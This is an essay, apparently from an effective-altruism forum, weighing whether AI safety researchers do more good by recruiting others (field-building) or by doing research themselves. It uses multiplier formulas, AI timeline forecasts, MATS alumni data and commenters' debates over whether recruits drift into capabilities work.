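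In making his recommendation, Ord assumed there was plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left roughly 25 to 35 years before most of the risk would arrive. One way an hour could become a hundred is by growing 20% a year for 25 years. At that rate, it would become only 6 hours in ten years and 1.7 hours in three.

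With less time, nearsightedness becomes less of a problem too. Researchers in 2026 can run experiments on systems that may be close to the ones they worry about, so they have less to gain by waiting. Recruiting therefore becomes less valuable and immediate research more valuable, even for someone whose forecast has not changed. A person who expected human-level AI in 2040 had 26 years left when Ord wrote and has 14 now. Ord expected the best career advice to shift from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

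In 2026 a forum moderator invited new comments on the copy of Ord's paper crossposted from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether effective altruists should have put more into growth over the previous decade. One commenter thought so, because the community still had too little talent and power for big problems and had several times diverted people and money from what was making it grow. Another complained that the discussion is dominated by people who expect dangerous AI soon. Neither offered data, and even if there was an opportunity to recruit more people in 2016, that would not show that recruiting is the better choice now.

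### A deadline for human research

Suppose human research keeps its full value until a certain date and has none afterwards. Ruth spends one year recruiting, and her recruits start work at the end of the second year. For each person she tries to recruit, c × q is 0.15, for example because she raises their chance of joining by 30 percentage points and recruits are half as productive as she is. The recruits work on problems as useful as hers and recruit nobody else.

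If the deadline is T years away, a recruit works for T − 2 years. Ruth gives up one year, so she breaks even when n × 0.15 × (T − 2) = 1.

| Years until the deadline | Years each recruit works | People Ruth has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 23 | 0.3 |

A figure below 1 means that a serious attempt to recruit one person is worth more, on average, than the year of research.

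A value of 0.15 is generous. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp redirected 5 to 10% of its participants. If Ruth redirected 7.5% of her students, and her recruits were half as productive as she is, she would need to teach four times as many people: about 27 with a three-year deadline, 3.3 with ten years and 1.2 with twenty-five. Teaching 27 students in a year is possible, so even a three-year deadline does not rule out recruiting, but it leaves very little room for anything to go wrong. If recruits take another six months to become productive, the number doubles to 53 with a three-year deadline but rises only from 3.3 to 3.6 with a ten-year one.

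Nobody knows the deadline, and planning only for the most likely one is a mistake. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the deadline is two years away and a 40% chance that it is ten. Her recruits will probably arrive too late, but they have a 40% chance of working for eight years, so their expected working time is 3.2 years. With c × q back at 0.15, she breaks even by reaching about two people.

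### When the deadline might come

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By their definition, a company would then rather rely on AI systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

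In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the head of the Alignment Research Center sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%.

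The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercial AI system could beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047.

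The next table treats each date as the deadline for human research. Ruth starts recruiting in January 2027, her recruits start work in January 2029, and c × q is 0.15.

| Deadline at the end of | Whose forecast | People Ruth has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Futures Project | No number is enough |
| 2030 | Patel | 3.3 |
| 2040 | Erdil | 0.6 |
| 2047 | Superforecasters | 0.4 |
| 2050 | Experts | 0.3 |

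There are good reasons to give the longest forecasts less weight than the size of the panel suggests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute panel also underestimated near-term progress. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

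The shortest forecast is uncertain for different reasons. Less than three months before their November update, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A report by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, did the most to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Since one report moved the forecast so far, another could move it back. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI development down, but Lifland and colleagues are calling for a slowdown. If some recruits help to bring one about, all the others will have more time.

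Ruth doesn't have to decide who is right. Unless she is nearly certain of the 2027 date, most of her recruits' expected working time comes from the chance that they will have long careers.

### Whether newcomers can still contribute

A deadline could arrive earlier for beginners than for experts. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028, guessed that about half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI at research, because it will improve faster than they can learn. The commenter would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment, such as introductory courses.

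If half of all recruits produce nothing, Ruth has to reach twice as many people. This matters a great deal with a three-year deadline, where the number rises from 6.7 to 13.3, but much less with a ten-year deadline, where it rises from 0.8 to 1.7. The true effect could be larger, because the recruits who do produce something may be the ones who would have entered the field anyway.

One person replied to the commenter that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that they do more good by helping others understand what is at stake or by building tools that help companies and countries coordinate. They added that newcomers do not need five years of research experience, since they can use AI to fill the gaps in what they know. The original commenter conceded that their own argument applies much less to policy and communications, but maintained that people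 who cannot contribute to research will find it hard to get mentors and collaborators. The commenter also thought that someone with little background in AI safety would soon be managing a group of AI agents, a job that another AI agent could do.

Work outside research does not always produce results quickly. A writer or an organiser may be useful within months, but a recruit who goes into politics may need a decade to reach an influential office.

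Research may not lose all its value at the deadline either. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems can continue what human researchers have begun. As long as at least one leading lab keeps releasing its models, people outside the labs can use nearly the best AI for their own research, even if the labs' leaders aren't interested in it. If so, a recruit who has spent a year learning which questions matter could be worth more after the deadline than before it. But deciding what AI should work on may take only a few people with good judgement, and a first-year recruit is unlikely to be one of them.

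Another comment on Bergal's post gave a reason to want recruits soon after they are trained, regardless of what AI can do. The commenter expected much more money for AI safety very soon, from Anthropic's staff and investors and from a public becoming more aware of the risks. Once money is plentiful, the main constraint is finding good people and projects to fund, and recruiting takes time to produce them. For a few years, then, a year of research could be worth more if it came later, because there would be money to support it.

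### Which timelines to plan for

A year of work may do more good if advanced AI arrives soon than if it arrives late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines a strategy's leverage as its expected impact given a particular date for advanced AI. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. To decide what to do, one multiplies the leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability.

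People who favour planning for automation in 2027 argue that fewer people are preparing for it and that an AI takeover is more likely then, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought accepts this but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30 to 50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.5 points there.

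Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition. Funders probably do not, because money is hard to spend well without time to train people or start organisations. Forethought concludes that direct work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated nearer two years from now, and funding has the most if it is automated nearer ten. Work on improving the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

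In this respect recruiting is more like funding than research, because it also produces results only after people have trained. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between 2 and 6 times as large, so recruiters would have time to change the size of the field in the 2035 scenario but not in the 2027 one. Forethought is not very confident in its numbers. It says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the most valuable futures in the 2027 scenario.

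Leverage changes the earlier calculation, in which Ruth gave a 60% chance to a two-year deadline and a 40% chance to a ten-year one. Suppose a year of her research is worth three times as much if the deadline is near. By recruiting, she gives up an expected 2.2 years of ordinary research (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) and has to reach 4.6 people instead of 2.1. So an experienced researcher who expects AI soon has a stronger reason to stay in research than the length of her recruits' careers alone would suggest.

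If Ruth recruits anyway, she can choose people who need less training. Forethought judges outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045, and Bergal's list of projects worth starting includes programmes for mid-career professionals. If Ruth recruits engineers who can start work as soon as her year of recruiting ends, then with a three-year deadline she has to reach 3.3 of them, compared with 6.7 students. With a 25-year deadline, the students' extra year of training hardly matters, and she can choose whoever will do the best work.

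## Recruits who work on the wrong thing or do harm

Ruth cannot decide what her recruits will work on. The usefulness of direction, u, is therefore the factor in the formula most likely to make the multiplier negative.

The usual worry is that recruits will go into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Suppose Ruth changes ten careers, and nine of the ten recruits do work as useful as hers. If the tenth does nothing useful, the average u is 0.9. If the tenth goes into capabilities research and does as much harm as each of the others does good, the average is 0.8. If the tenth does nine times as much harm, the average is zero, and Ruth's recruiting has done no net good.

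### A recruit who joined OpenAI

Adam Scholl spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit at its AIRCS workshops on AI risk. Scholl chose this work largely because of the multiplier argument. The participant Scholl most obviously influenced seemed quite uninterested in AI safety when they first talked, but by the end reported deciding to work on it. A few months later this person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it when Scholl told the story in 2025.

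A survey taken on the last day would have recorded this as a success, with a high counterfactual share. Scholl calls such cases "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. But Scholl guesses that the workshops did more good than harm overall, and thinks that when they failed, it was mostly by achieving too little.

Scholl's general argument is that multiplier effects are "low-information, high-leverage bets". A single conversation can redirect the whole career of a very able person, which is why recruiting can have such a high multiplier. But after talking to a recruit for a few hours, a recruiter has little idea of the recruit's goals and reasoning, and almost no control over what the recruit does next. The effects of a recruit's work are harder to predict than the effects of one's own, because the recruit chooses the work. Even the effects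 of one's own work are hard to predict. The chemist Fritz Haber discovered how to mass-produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and plausibly both saved and killed millions of people.

Scholl suggests that recruiters check for two reasons the odds might be worse than they look. One is that people who are easy to influence, especially quickly, may also be more confused about strategy, or easier to confuse, so the next person they talk to might redirect them again. The other is that there may be more easy ways to increase the risk from AI than to reduce it.

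If Scholl's first suspicion is right, c tends to be lower when u is higher. A student who has worried about AI for years will probably choose a sensible problem, but might well have entered the field without Ruth. A student who had never thought about AI is more likely to have changed careers because of her, but she knows less about what that student will do. In 2023 MATS described several precautions against training people who would end up in capabilities research. It advertised mainly through AI safety groups and websites, paid much less than an industry internship, and asked applicants hard questions about AI safety. These measures probably raise u, but they also select people who were likely to enter the field anyway.

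### Recruits who drift to easier problems

Recruits can also be of little use without doing harm. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic named Jeremy wrote that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate". Jeremy argued that recruits tend to move from the right problem to one that is easier but ultimately useless. Jeremy thought that MATS had made this mistake by dropping almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and adding many who worked on easy, useless ones.

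Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the complaint referred to two mentors. Kidd wrote that both did important research and that dropping them was a tough decision, based on advice from a committee of experts and feedback from past fellows. One of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee researcher. Kidd disagreed that the new mentors were working on useless problems, but admitted that the choice of committee members inevitably introduces some bias.

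Jeremy conceded that the original comment was a "very low effort criticism without argument" and called MATS the best-run organisation Jeremy had come across. But Jeremy did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. Most of their disagreements were about things Jeremy thought a majority of alignment researchers get wrong, so a committee of experts from the field would probably make the same mistakes.

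Two other commenters on the post suggested why recruits might drift. A MATS mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show to others, even if their mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. Most of the projects shown at the end of a recent cohort looked shallow to this mentor, who had since started choosing fellows who would be happy to sit and think. Another critic said that an ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its work is useful, while an AI safety charity gets its feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige, and so may drift towards work that the AI companies want. Kidd agreed that this was a danger, and said that MATS picks some mentors for diversity and puts people with divergent views on its selection committee.

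If four in five of Ruth's recruits drifted to useless problems, u would be 0.2. In Wage's case, M would fall from 19 to 3.8. With the values used earlier, Ruth would have to reach 4.2 people instead of 0.8 if the deadline for human research were ten years away, and 33 instead of 6.7 if it were three years away.

But u measures recruits relative to the recruiter. If Jeremy is right about most of the field, Ruth's own research may well be useless too, and then she would lose little by giving it up. The objection matters most to the few researchers who are already working on the right problem and would have trouble persuading recruits to work on it too.

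### Whether the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* worried that field-building trains people for capabilities research and so brings dangerous AI closer. Another replied, using invented numbers, that if there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The second commenter thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of all fellows would go into capabilities.

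The ratio is the right measure if dangerous AI will arrive after a fixed amount of capabilities work, say 100,000 researcher-years, and what matters is how much safety research people have done by then.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Years until dangerous AI | 10 | 9.5 |
| Researcher-years of safety work by then | 10,000 | 14,300 |

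In this model, dangerous AI arrives almost six months sooner, but safety researchers get 43% more done, so recruiting could be worthwhile even if most recruits went into capabilities. If MATS added 1,000 people, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would improve as long as more than 91 of them went into safety.

The model probably exaggerates how much the extra capabilities researchers speed up progress, because progress also depends on computing power. But it is too favourable to recruiting in other ways. It treats extra researchers as a substitute for time, so 1,500 people working for 9.5 years achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. If some safety research has to go through many stages in order, as Ord suggested, extra people cannot fully make up for lost months. They also cannot give governments and the public more time to prepare.

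The defence also depends on everyone counted as a safety researcher improving safety. A commenter objected that some alignment research speeds up capabilities by making current systems more useful, without leading to methods that would work on far more powerful ones. If 300 of the 500 safety recruits did such work, the new ratio would be 10,800 to 1,200, or 9:1. That is still better than 10:1, but most of the improvement would be lost.

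The harm also depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. If so, those who end up in capabilities do little extra harm, and each one who switches from capabilities to safety improves the ratio both by adding a safety researcher and by removing a capabilities researcher. The AIRCS participant had no previous job in machine learning, so on Scholl's account that recruit was a pure addition to capabilities.

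Even if all its assumptions hold, the ratio defence shows only that recruiting does more good than harm. It compares adding 1,000 people with adding nobody. To decide whether to recruit, Ruth has to compare the net good from recruiting with the good her own research would do.

### Where MATS alumni work

Far fewer than half of recruits seem to go into capabilities work. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. People who had left for capabilities work may have been less inclined to reply. In the 2025 survey, whose respondents MATS considers unusually engaged and successful, the share who reported working at a non-profit or company focused on AI safety ranged from 50% to over 80%,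 depending on the cohort.

When Scholl described the AIRCS case in 2025, Kidd estimated that 80% of all MATS alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies. In a later comment on Bergal's post, Kidd cited MATS's longitudinal career data, which showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% are still in safety, that puts about 10% in capabilities. The 2% excluded capabilities work at smaller companies, which might explain some of the difference.

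Scholl was more alarmed by another of Kidd's figures, that about 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Some people call such work "safetywashing" because they think it makes a company look safer than it is. Kidd disagrees on the whole and would like more people to work on safety at Anthropic, but considers the concern valid. Kidd also acknowledged that companies alumni join today may later turn out to be harmful, since OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers when AIRCS was running. Oliver Habryka argued in the same thread that working at the leading companies has put many people under pressure to understate the risks.

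The figures depend far more on this disagreement than on the exact number of alumni working on capabilities. Someone who thinks all safety work at for-profit companies is harmful would count about 58% of alumni as helping and 32% as doing harm, a ratio of less than 2:1. That view is hard to defend for every company, because the 22% includes people at firms that do not build frontier AI systems.

Kidd has also become less worried about each person who goes into capabilities, but did not say what had changed. In 2023 MATS thought that adding one of its median fellows to safety would offset adding five to ten median capabilities researchers, because there were more easy gains left in safety and most capabilities researchers worked on harmless things such as image generation. Kidd now thinks it would take about 100 median capabilities researchers to cancel out one in safety, although 10 "isn't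 crazy".

This revision hardly changes the average u, because eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If each safety alumnus has a u of 1, the average over all nine is 0.89 on Kidd's new estimate and 0.87 if one safety researcher offsets only five in capabilities. Even if a capabilities researcher did as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the average would be 0.78. It would reach zero only if one capabilities researcher undid the work of eight safety researchers.

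A median can fail to reflect rare cases of that kind, because a founder may do far more harm than an employee. Habryka predicted that encouraging young people to start AI safety organisations would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the leading AI developers. These environments are simulated tasks in which an AI system learns by trial and error, and Habryka expects most of them to make systems more capable without making them safer. Kidd knew of two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and expected many more such companies within a year or two. Another commenter thought environments designed to make AI systems lie less would be good for safety.

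Another commenter argued that AI safety founders should avoid risk because there is no limit to the harm a safety organisation can do. Investors in ordinary start-ups can afford to back wild ideas because they cannot lose more than they put in. Kidd replied that it is relatively hard for a start-up to do significant harm when so many others are already working to advance AI, unless it becomes a major AI developer or runs a toxic advocacy campaign.

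MATS does not have good evidence on how much its alumni's work is worth. In its job advertisement for an *Impact Analyst*, MATS calls its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be".

### When the recruiter's priorities change

A recruiter may change their mind about what to work on, so that a recruit who does what the recruiter originally wanted is now working on the wrong thing. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey argued that recruits often don't change direction when their recruiters do. The effective altruism movement told its members to help answer a question, not to absorb a fixed ideology. According to Carey, their habits and attitudes hardened anyway, and when leaders turned to what they considered higher priorities, members complained that the movement no longer represented them.

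A commenter called AGB replied that changing priorities are a reason to recruit. In AGB's example, you can spend 2015 either working on cause P or recruiting, and you expect a year of recruiting to add two years of work by people as able as you. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you consider ten times as valuable as P, but only 25% of your recruits have moved with you. Recruiting has therefore added six months of work on Q, which are worth five years on P. It did five times as much good as a year of direct work on P, when you had expected it to do twice as much.

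AGB left out the recruits who stayed with P. They add another year and a half of work on P, which brings the total to 6.5. The formula gives the same total: the average u is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1, or 3.25, times two years of work. AGB thought that direct work could do more good than recruiting if 99% of recruits failed to follow. That is true only if work on P has no value. If it keeps its original value, recruiting still does about 2.2 times as much good as direct work.

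So recruits who don't change their minds are no worse than the recruiter originally expected, and any who do are a bonus. The bonus is largest when ideas about what to do are improving quickly, and smaller for a recruiter who has already worked out what to do.

Carey accepted this and added a note to the post saying that the point about hardened ideas does not count against Wage's argument as such. But Carey still thought that the bonus is small in practice, because recruits update their views only a little. Carey also thought that recruiting while uncertain has drawbacks, because recruiters' own ideas harden as they repeat them to newcomers, and they lose time for thinking. Carey concluded that recruitment is "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty".

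On AGB's numbers, each year you spend on P instead of Q loses the equivalent of nine years of work on P. Recruiting beats direct work by four years of work on P (5 − 1), so the advantage disappears if recruiting delays your discovery of Q by more than about five months. If you include the recruits who stayed with P, the limit is about seven months. Neither Carey nor AGB offered evidence on how long the delay might be. For Ruth, the delay probably depends on whether she keeps up with research while she teaches.

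### Whether field-building sped up AI

The most serious charge against past field-building is that it helped create the companies now building the most powerful AI systems. A commenter on Bergal's post wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter argued that field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies count, though it isn't clear that they should.

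Habryka replied that the overall effect was plausibly negative, but not obviously so. Anyone who defines field-building broadly enough to blame it for the companies must also credit it with the benefits of the same efforts. These include a long public record of altruistic concern about AI, and one of the few communities that people now turn to for understanding what is happening. These benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up.

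Bergal agrees that harms and benefits should be counted in the same way, and thinks the world would be worse off without the movement. Bergal thinks field-building did not speed AI up enough to deprive society of much useful preparation time, and that without it people would face the same risks with less understanding of them. Despite the AIRCS case, Scholl also does not think keeping quiet would have been better. Scholl expects early attempts to solve such a confusing problem to go wrong often, and can hardly imagine humanity surviving if nobody had made the problem known.

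None of them can test these beliefs, because the beliefs depend on how AI would have developed without the movement. If other people would have founded similar companies a year or two later, field-building sped up AI development only briefly. If it also determined who leads those companies and how seriously they take the risks, its effects could be much larger, for better or worse.

Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. Bergal cites the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to effective altruist causes who was later convicted of fraud, as a substantial harm from work on catastrophic risks.

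For Ruth, the effect of one more recruit now matters more than the whole movement's record. Bergal expects field-building to speed AI up much less in future than it did in the past, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for reasons unrelated to its risks. This is a good argument about ordinary recruits, since one more engineer makes little difference to a very large industry, but it is less reassuring about the rare recruit who might start or lead a major company. If one recruit in a thousand did as much harm as the other 999 together did good, the average u would be zero.

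Both Bergal and Habryka would judge each kind of field-building separately. Habryka is confident that some kinds are very good and others very bad, and thinks one can often tell which in advance, roughly by looking at the jobs a programme leads to. Habryka expects a programme to do harm if those jobs mostly reward people for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and to do good if they reward people for helping others understand the situation accurately. By that test, a course like Ruth's could be good or bad depending on which employers she invites to meet her students.

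## What the recruiter gives up

In Wage's case, the direct work forgone (D) is two years, because the recruiter stops doing research for that long. But D is an opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a person could otherwise have done with the time, so two people who give up the same two years can lose very different amounts.

Suppose each year Ruth teaches her course, she recruits people who will go on to do as much research as an average researcher does in three years. Ruth is an average researcher, so her M is 3. Leon, the best researcher in the field, does seven times as much research as Ruth.

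Suppose Leon also attracts stronger students, so Leon's course is worth twice as much as Ruth's. Leon is then better at both jobs. The table shows the value of a year of each person's work in each job, in years of average research.

| | Year of research | Year of recruiting | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Leon | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |

If Ruth recruits and Leon does research, they produce 10 units a year between them. They would produce 9 if both recruited, 8 if both did research, and 7 if they swapped jobs. Although Leon recruits twice as well as Ruth, she has a comparative advantage in recruiting because she gives up much less research to do it.

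Being good at recruiting is therefore not enough reason to recruit. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining 80,000 Hours, advises: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." This is poor advice for Leon. It suits people who are good at many things but would not stand out as researchers, because small field-building organisations need versatile staff, while research jobs reward depth.

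### Costs that outlast the recruiting

Time away from research can also make a person a worse researcher afterwards. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-builders tend to develop less specialised expertise, have less visible work to show, and may get less guidance from experienced colleagues. It also thinks people generally find it easier to move from direct work to field-building than to move back. If two years of recruiting left Ruth 5% less productive for the remaining 38 years of her career, she would lose another 1.9 years of work. D would rise from 2 to 3.9, and M in Wage's case would fall from 19 to 9.7.

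Someone at the start of a career may lose less. According to 80,000 Hours, many senior people in AI safety organisations began as field-builders, and a successful project can grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought able people overestimate the risk of being unable to return. The commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving insure them by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to anyone who tries field-building, fails and cannot find another decent job. This would protect the recruiter's income, but the field would still lose the research they would have done.

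### The average recruiter and the next one

80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot Impact works out to about 14 careers for each of its seven employees. This is an average, and an eighth employee might add far fewer, or more if BlueDot were short of that person's skills.

Averages from successful organisations also leave out the failures. If ten people each start a programme, and nine change nobody's career while the tenth changes 50, the average is five. Someone who looks only at the surviving programme will expect 50. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood told Bergal that any rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong. That is true of MATS, but MATS is famous because it succeeded, and the same rule may have been right about programmes that failed and were forgotten.

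The value of one more recruiter also changes over time. When Bergal joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, the job was half grantmaking for technical research and half grantmaking for capacity-building. Bergal later moved to capacity-building full-time, after coming to think that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. By 2026 Bergal thought the opportunities in technical grantmaking looked significantly better than they had in 2021, though capacity-building was still "massively underrated". Bergal was comparing two kinds of grantmaking, so this is only indirect evidence about how a researcher should spend two years.

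### Bergal's claim about marginal hires

Bergal claims that many marginal hires, both technical and policy staff, at organisations such as Apollo, METR, RAND, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good in field-building. By this Bergal means founding a top capacity-building organisation or helping to set its strategy as an early employee.

D should be small for a marginal hire, who is the person an organisation could most easily do without. But 80,000 Hours reports that the few applicants who have what employers want tend to get several offers, and that employers sometimes struggle to fill senior posts at all. Anyone who could set a new organisation's strategy may well be one of those applicants, and D would then be large. A small D is most plausible for people whose main talents would go unused in a research job. Bergal recommends recruiting to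 people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject.

Bergal admits to lacking a rigorous comparison, and the post instead offers the opinions of four people who know capacity-building well but work on other things. Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin are Bergal's colleagues at Coefficient Giving. Hazell would move "a decent number" of people out of research and policy, and Levin sees many projects that lack a founder or a couple of great hires. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, both from Redwood, are more guarded. Greenblatt stresses helping with capacity-building alongside research, and Shlegeris does not know how many people could do what Bergal describes. Since Bergal chose whom to ask, the four opinions are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

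### How scarce field-builders are

Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) give the most detailed staffing figures in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. By "generalists" they mean people such as programme managers, field-builders, operations staff and founders. They expect about 20 fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, and about seven programmes to produce about 300 generalists. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five are qualified, because few combine general competence with commitment and a good knowledge of AI safety.

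Hardly any of the 300 are training to be field-builders. Of the seven programmes, one trains journalists, two support entrepreneurs, two prepare people for policy work and one teaches communications. Only Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains people to run university groups. Topaz and colleagues estimate that Pathfinder and a few places on another fellowship lead to only 5 to 10 field-builder hires each year. The research total is less certain because it is partly extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024 and may double-count anyone who does two fellowships in a year.

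Topaz and colleagues argue that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that this shortage now limits what the field can do with its money and ideas. They do not claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. They also think that each additional researcher adds less than before, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. If so, Ruth gives up less by leaving research, but her recruits also add less if they become researchers. The two effects cancel unless her recruits fill the scarcer jobs or are much better researchers than most newcomers.

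The main sources on this shortage all have an interest in it. Topaz and colleagues used their post to announce a residency for generalists that Kairos and Constellation run. Bergal's team funds Constellation, MATS and 80,000 Hours. Kidd, who makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders*, states the conflict of interest openly. These interests don't make the hiring figures wrong, but the similar conclusions of Topaz, Bergal and 80,000 Hours are not independent, because Bergal and Topaz both gave feedback on drafts of 80,000 Hours' article.

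*AI safety is maturing* gives a more mixed picture. Its authors were already finishing their post when they first saw the one by Topaz and colleagues. They approached about 20 organisations and based their findings on eight interviews, mostly with field-building and governance groups. Several people told them that the field has plenty of keen junior generalists but lacks senior ones with years of experience in management or operations. Hiring such staff was not a major problem for one small research organisation, because it had found the person it needed through a referral.

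Most of the organisations hired mainly through personal connections, so they may have caused some of the shortage themselves. One reader, who runs a careers course for experienced professionals, was surprised to hear that such people were scarce, since many on the course wanted to work on AI safety. Where employers are overlooking qualified people, better hiring would help more than another researcher moving into field-building.

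### When more recruits add little

A field gains little from attracting more newcomers if it cannot train or employ them. MATS Research found in interviews that organisations were extremely selective because they lacked senior supervisors, and that AI was raising the standard junior people had to meet.

This shortage makes Ruth's departure a greater loss, because she has enough experience to supervise others. Suppose she could supervise four juniors a year alongside her research, each half as productive as she is, and that her supervision would make each of them useful six months sooner. She would then add the equivalent of one year of her own work every year. If she recruited for two years, the field would lose the equivalent of four years of her work instead of two, which halves M.

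Other evidence suggests that the field lacks good mentors and good applicants more than it lacks places. Kidd reports that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so plenty of people are willing to mentor. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. An additional average applicant therefore adds almost nothing, but an excellent one could take an empty place. Ruth would do better to spend a month persuading one outstanding engineer than to recruit from a full lecture hall.

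Jobs can also run short. *There should be more AI safety orgs* describes an earlier period in which training programmes and employers were turning away people the author considered strong. Independent research was not a realistic alternative for most of them, particularly those with families, because it offers little security. In those conditions, founding an organisation with ten posts helps more than finding ten extra applicants.

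Research can also bring people into the field without a recruiter. Ord and Cotton-Barratt both argued that a movement needs credible work to show newcomers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety that set off a wide public debate and probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. It says direct work could also be the best way for someone with exceptional prospects in research or policy to build the field.

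### Whether field-builders need research experience

In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Neel Nanda recommended that people generally get some experience in AI safety before starting an organisation in the field, including a field-building one. Founders constantly have to judge what is best, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. Nanda thought field-building was somewhat less risky than founding a research organisation but still required good connections and a sense of what works.

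Oliver Habryka made a similar criticism of MATS. Habryka thinks its biggest problem is that almost nobody on the staff is a great researcher or even attempts the kind of work MATS teaches, which makes the programme much harder to steer.

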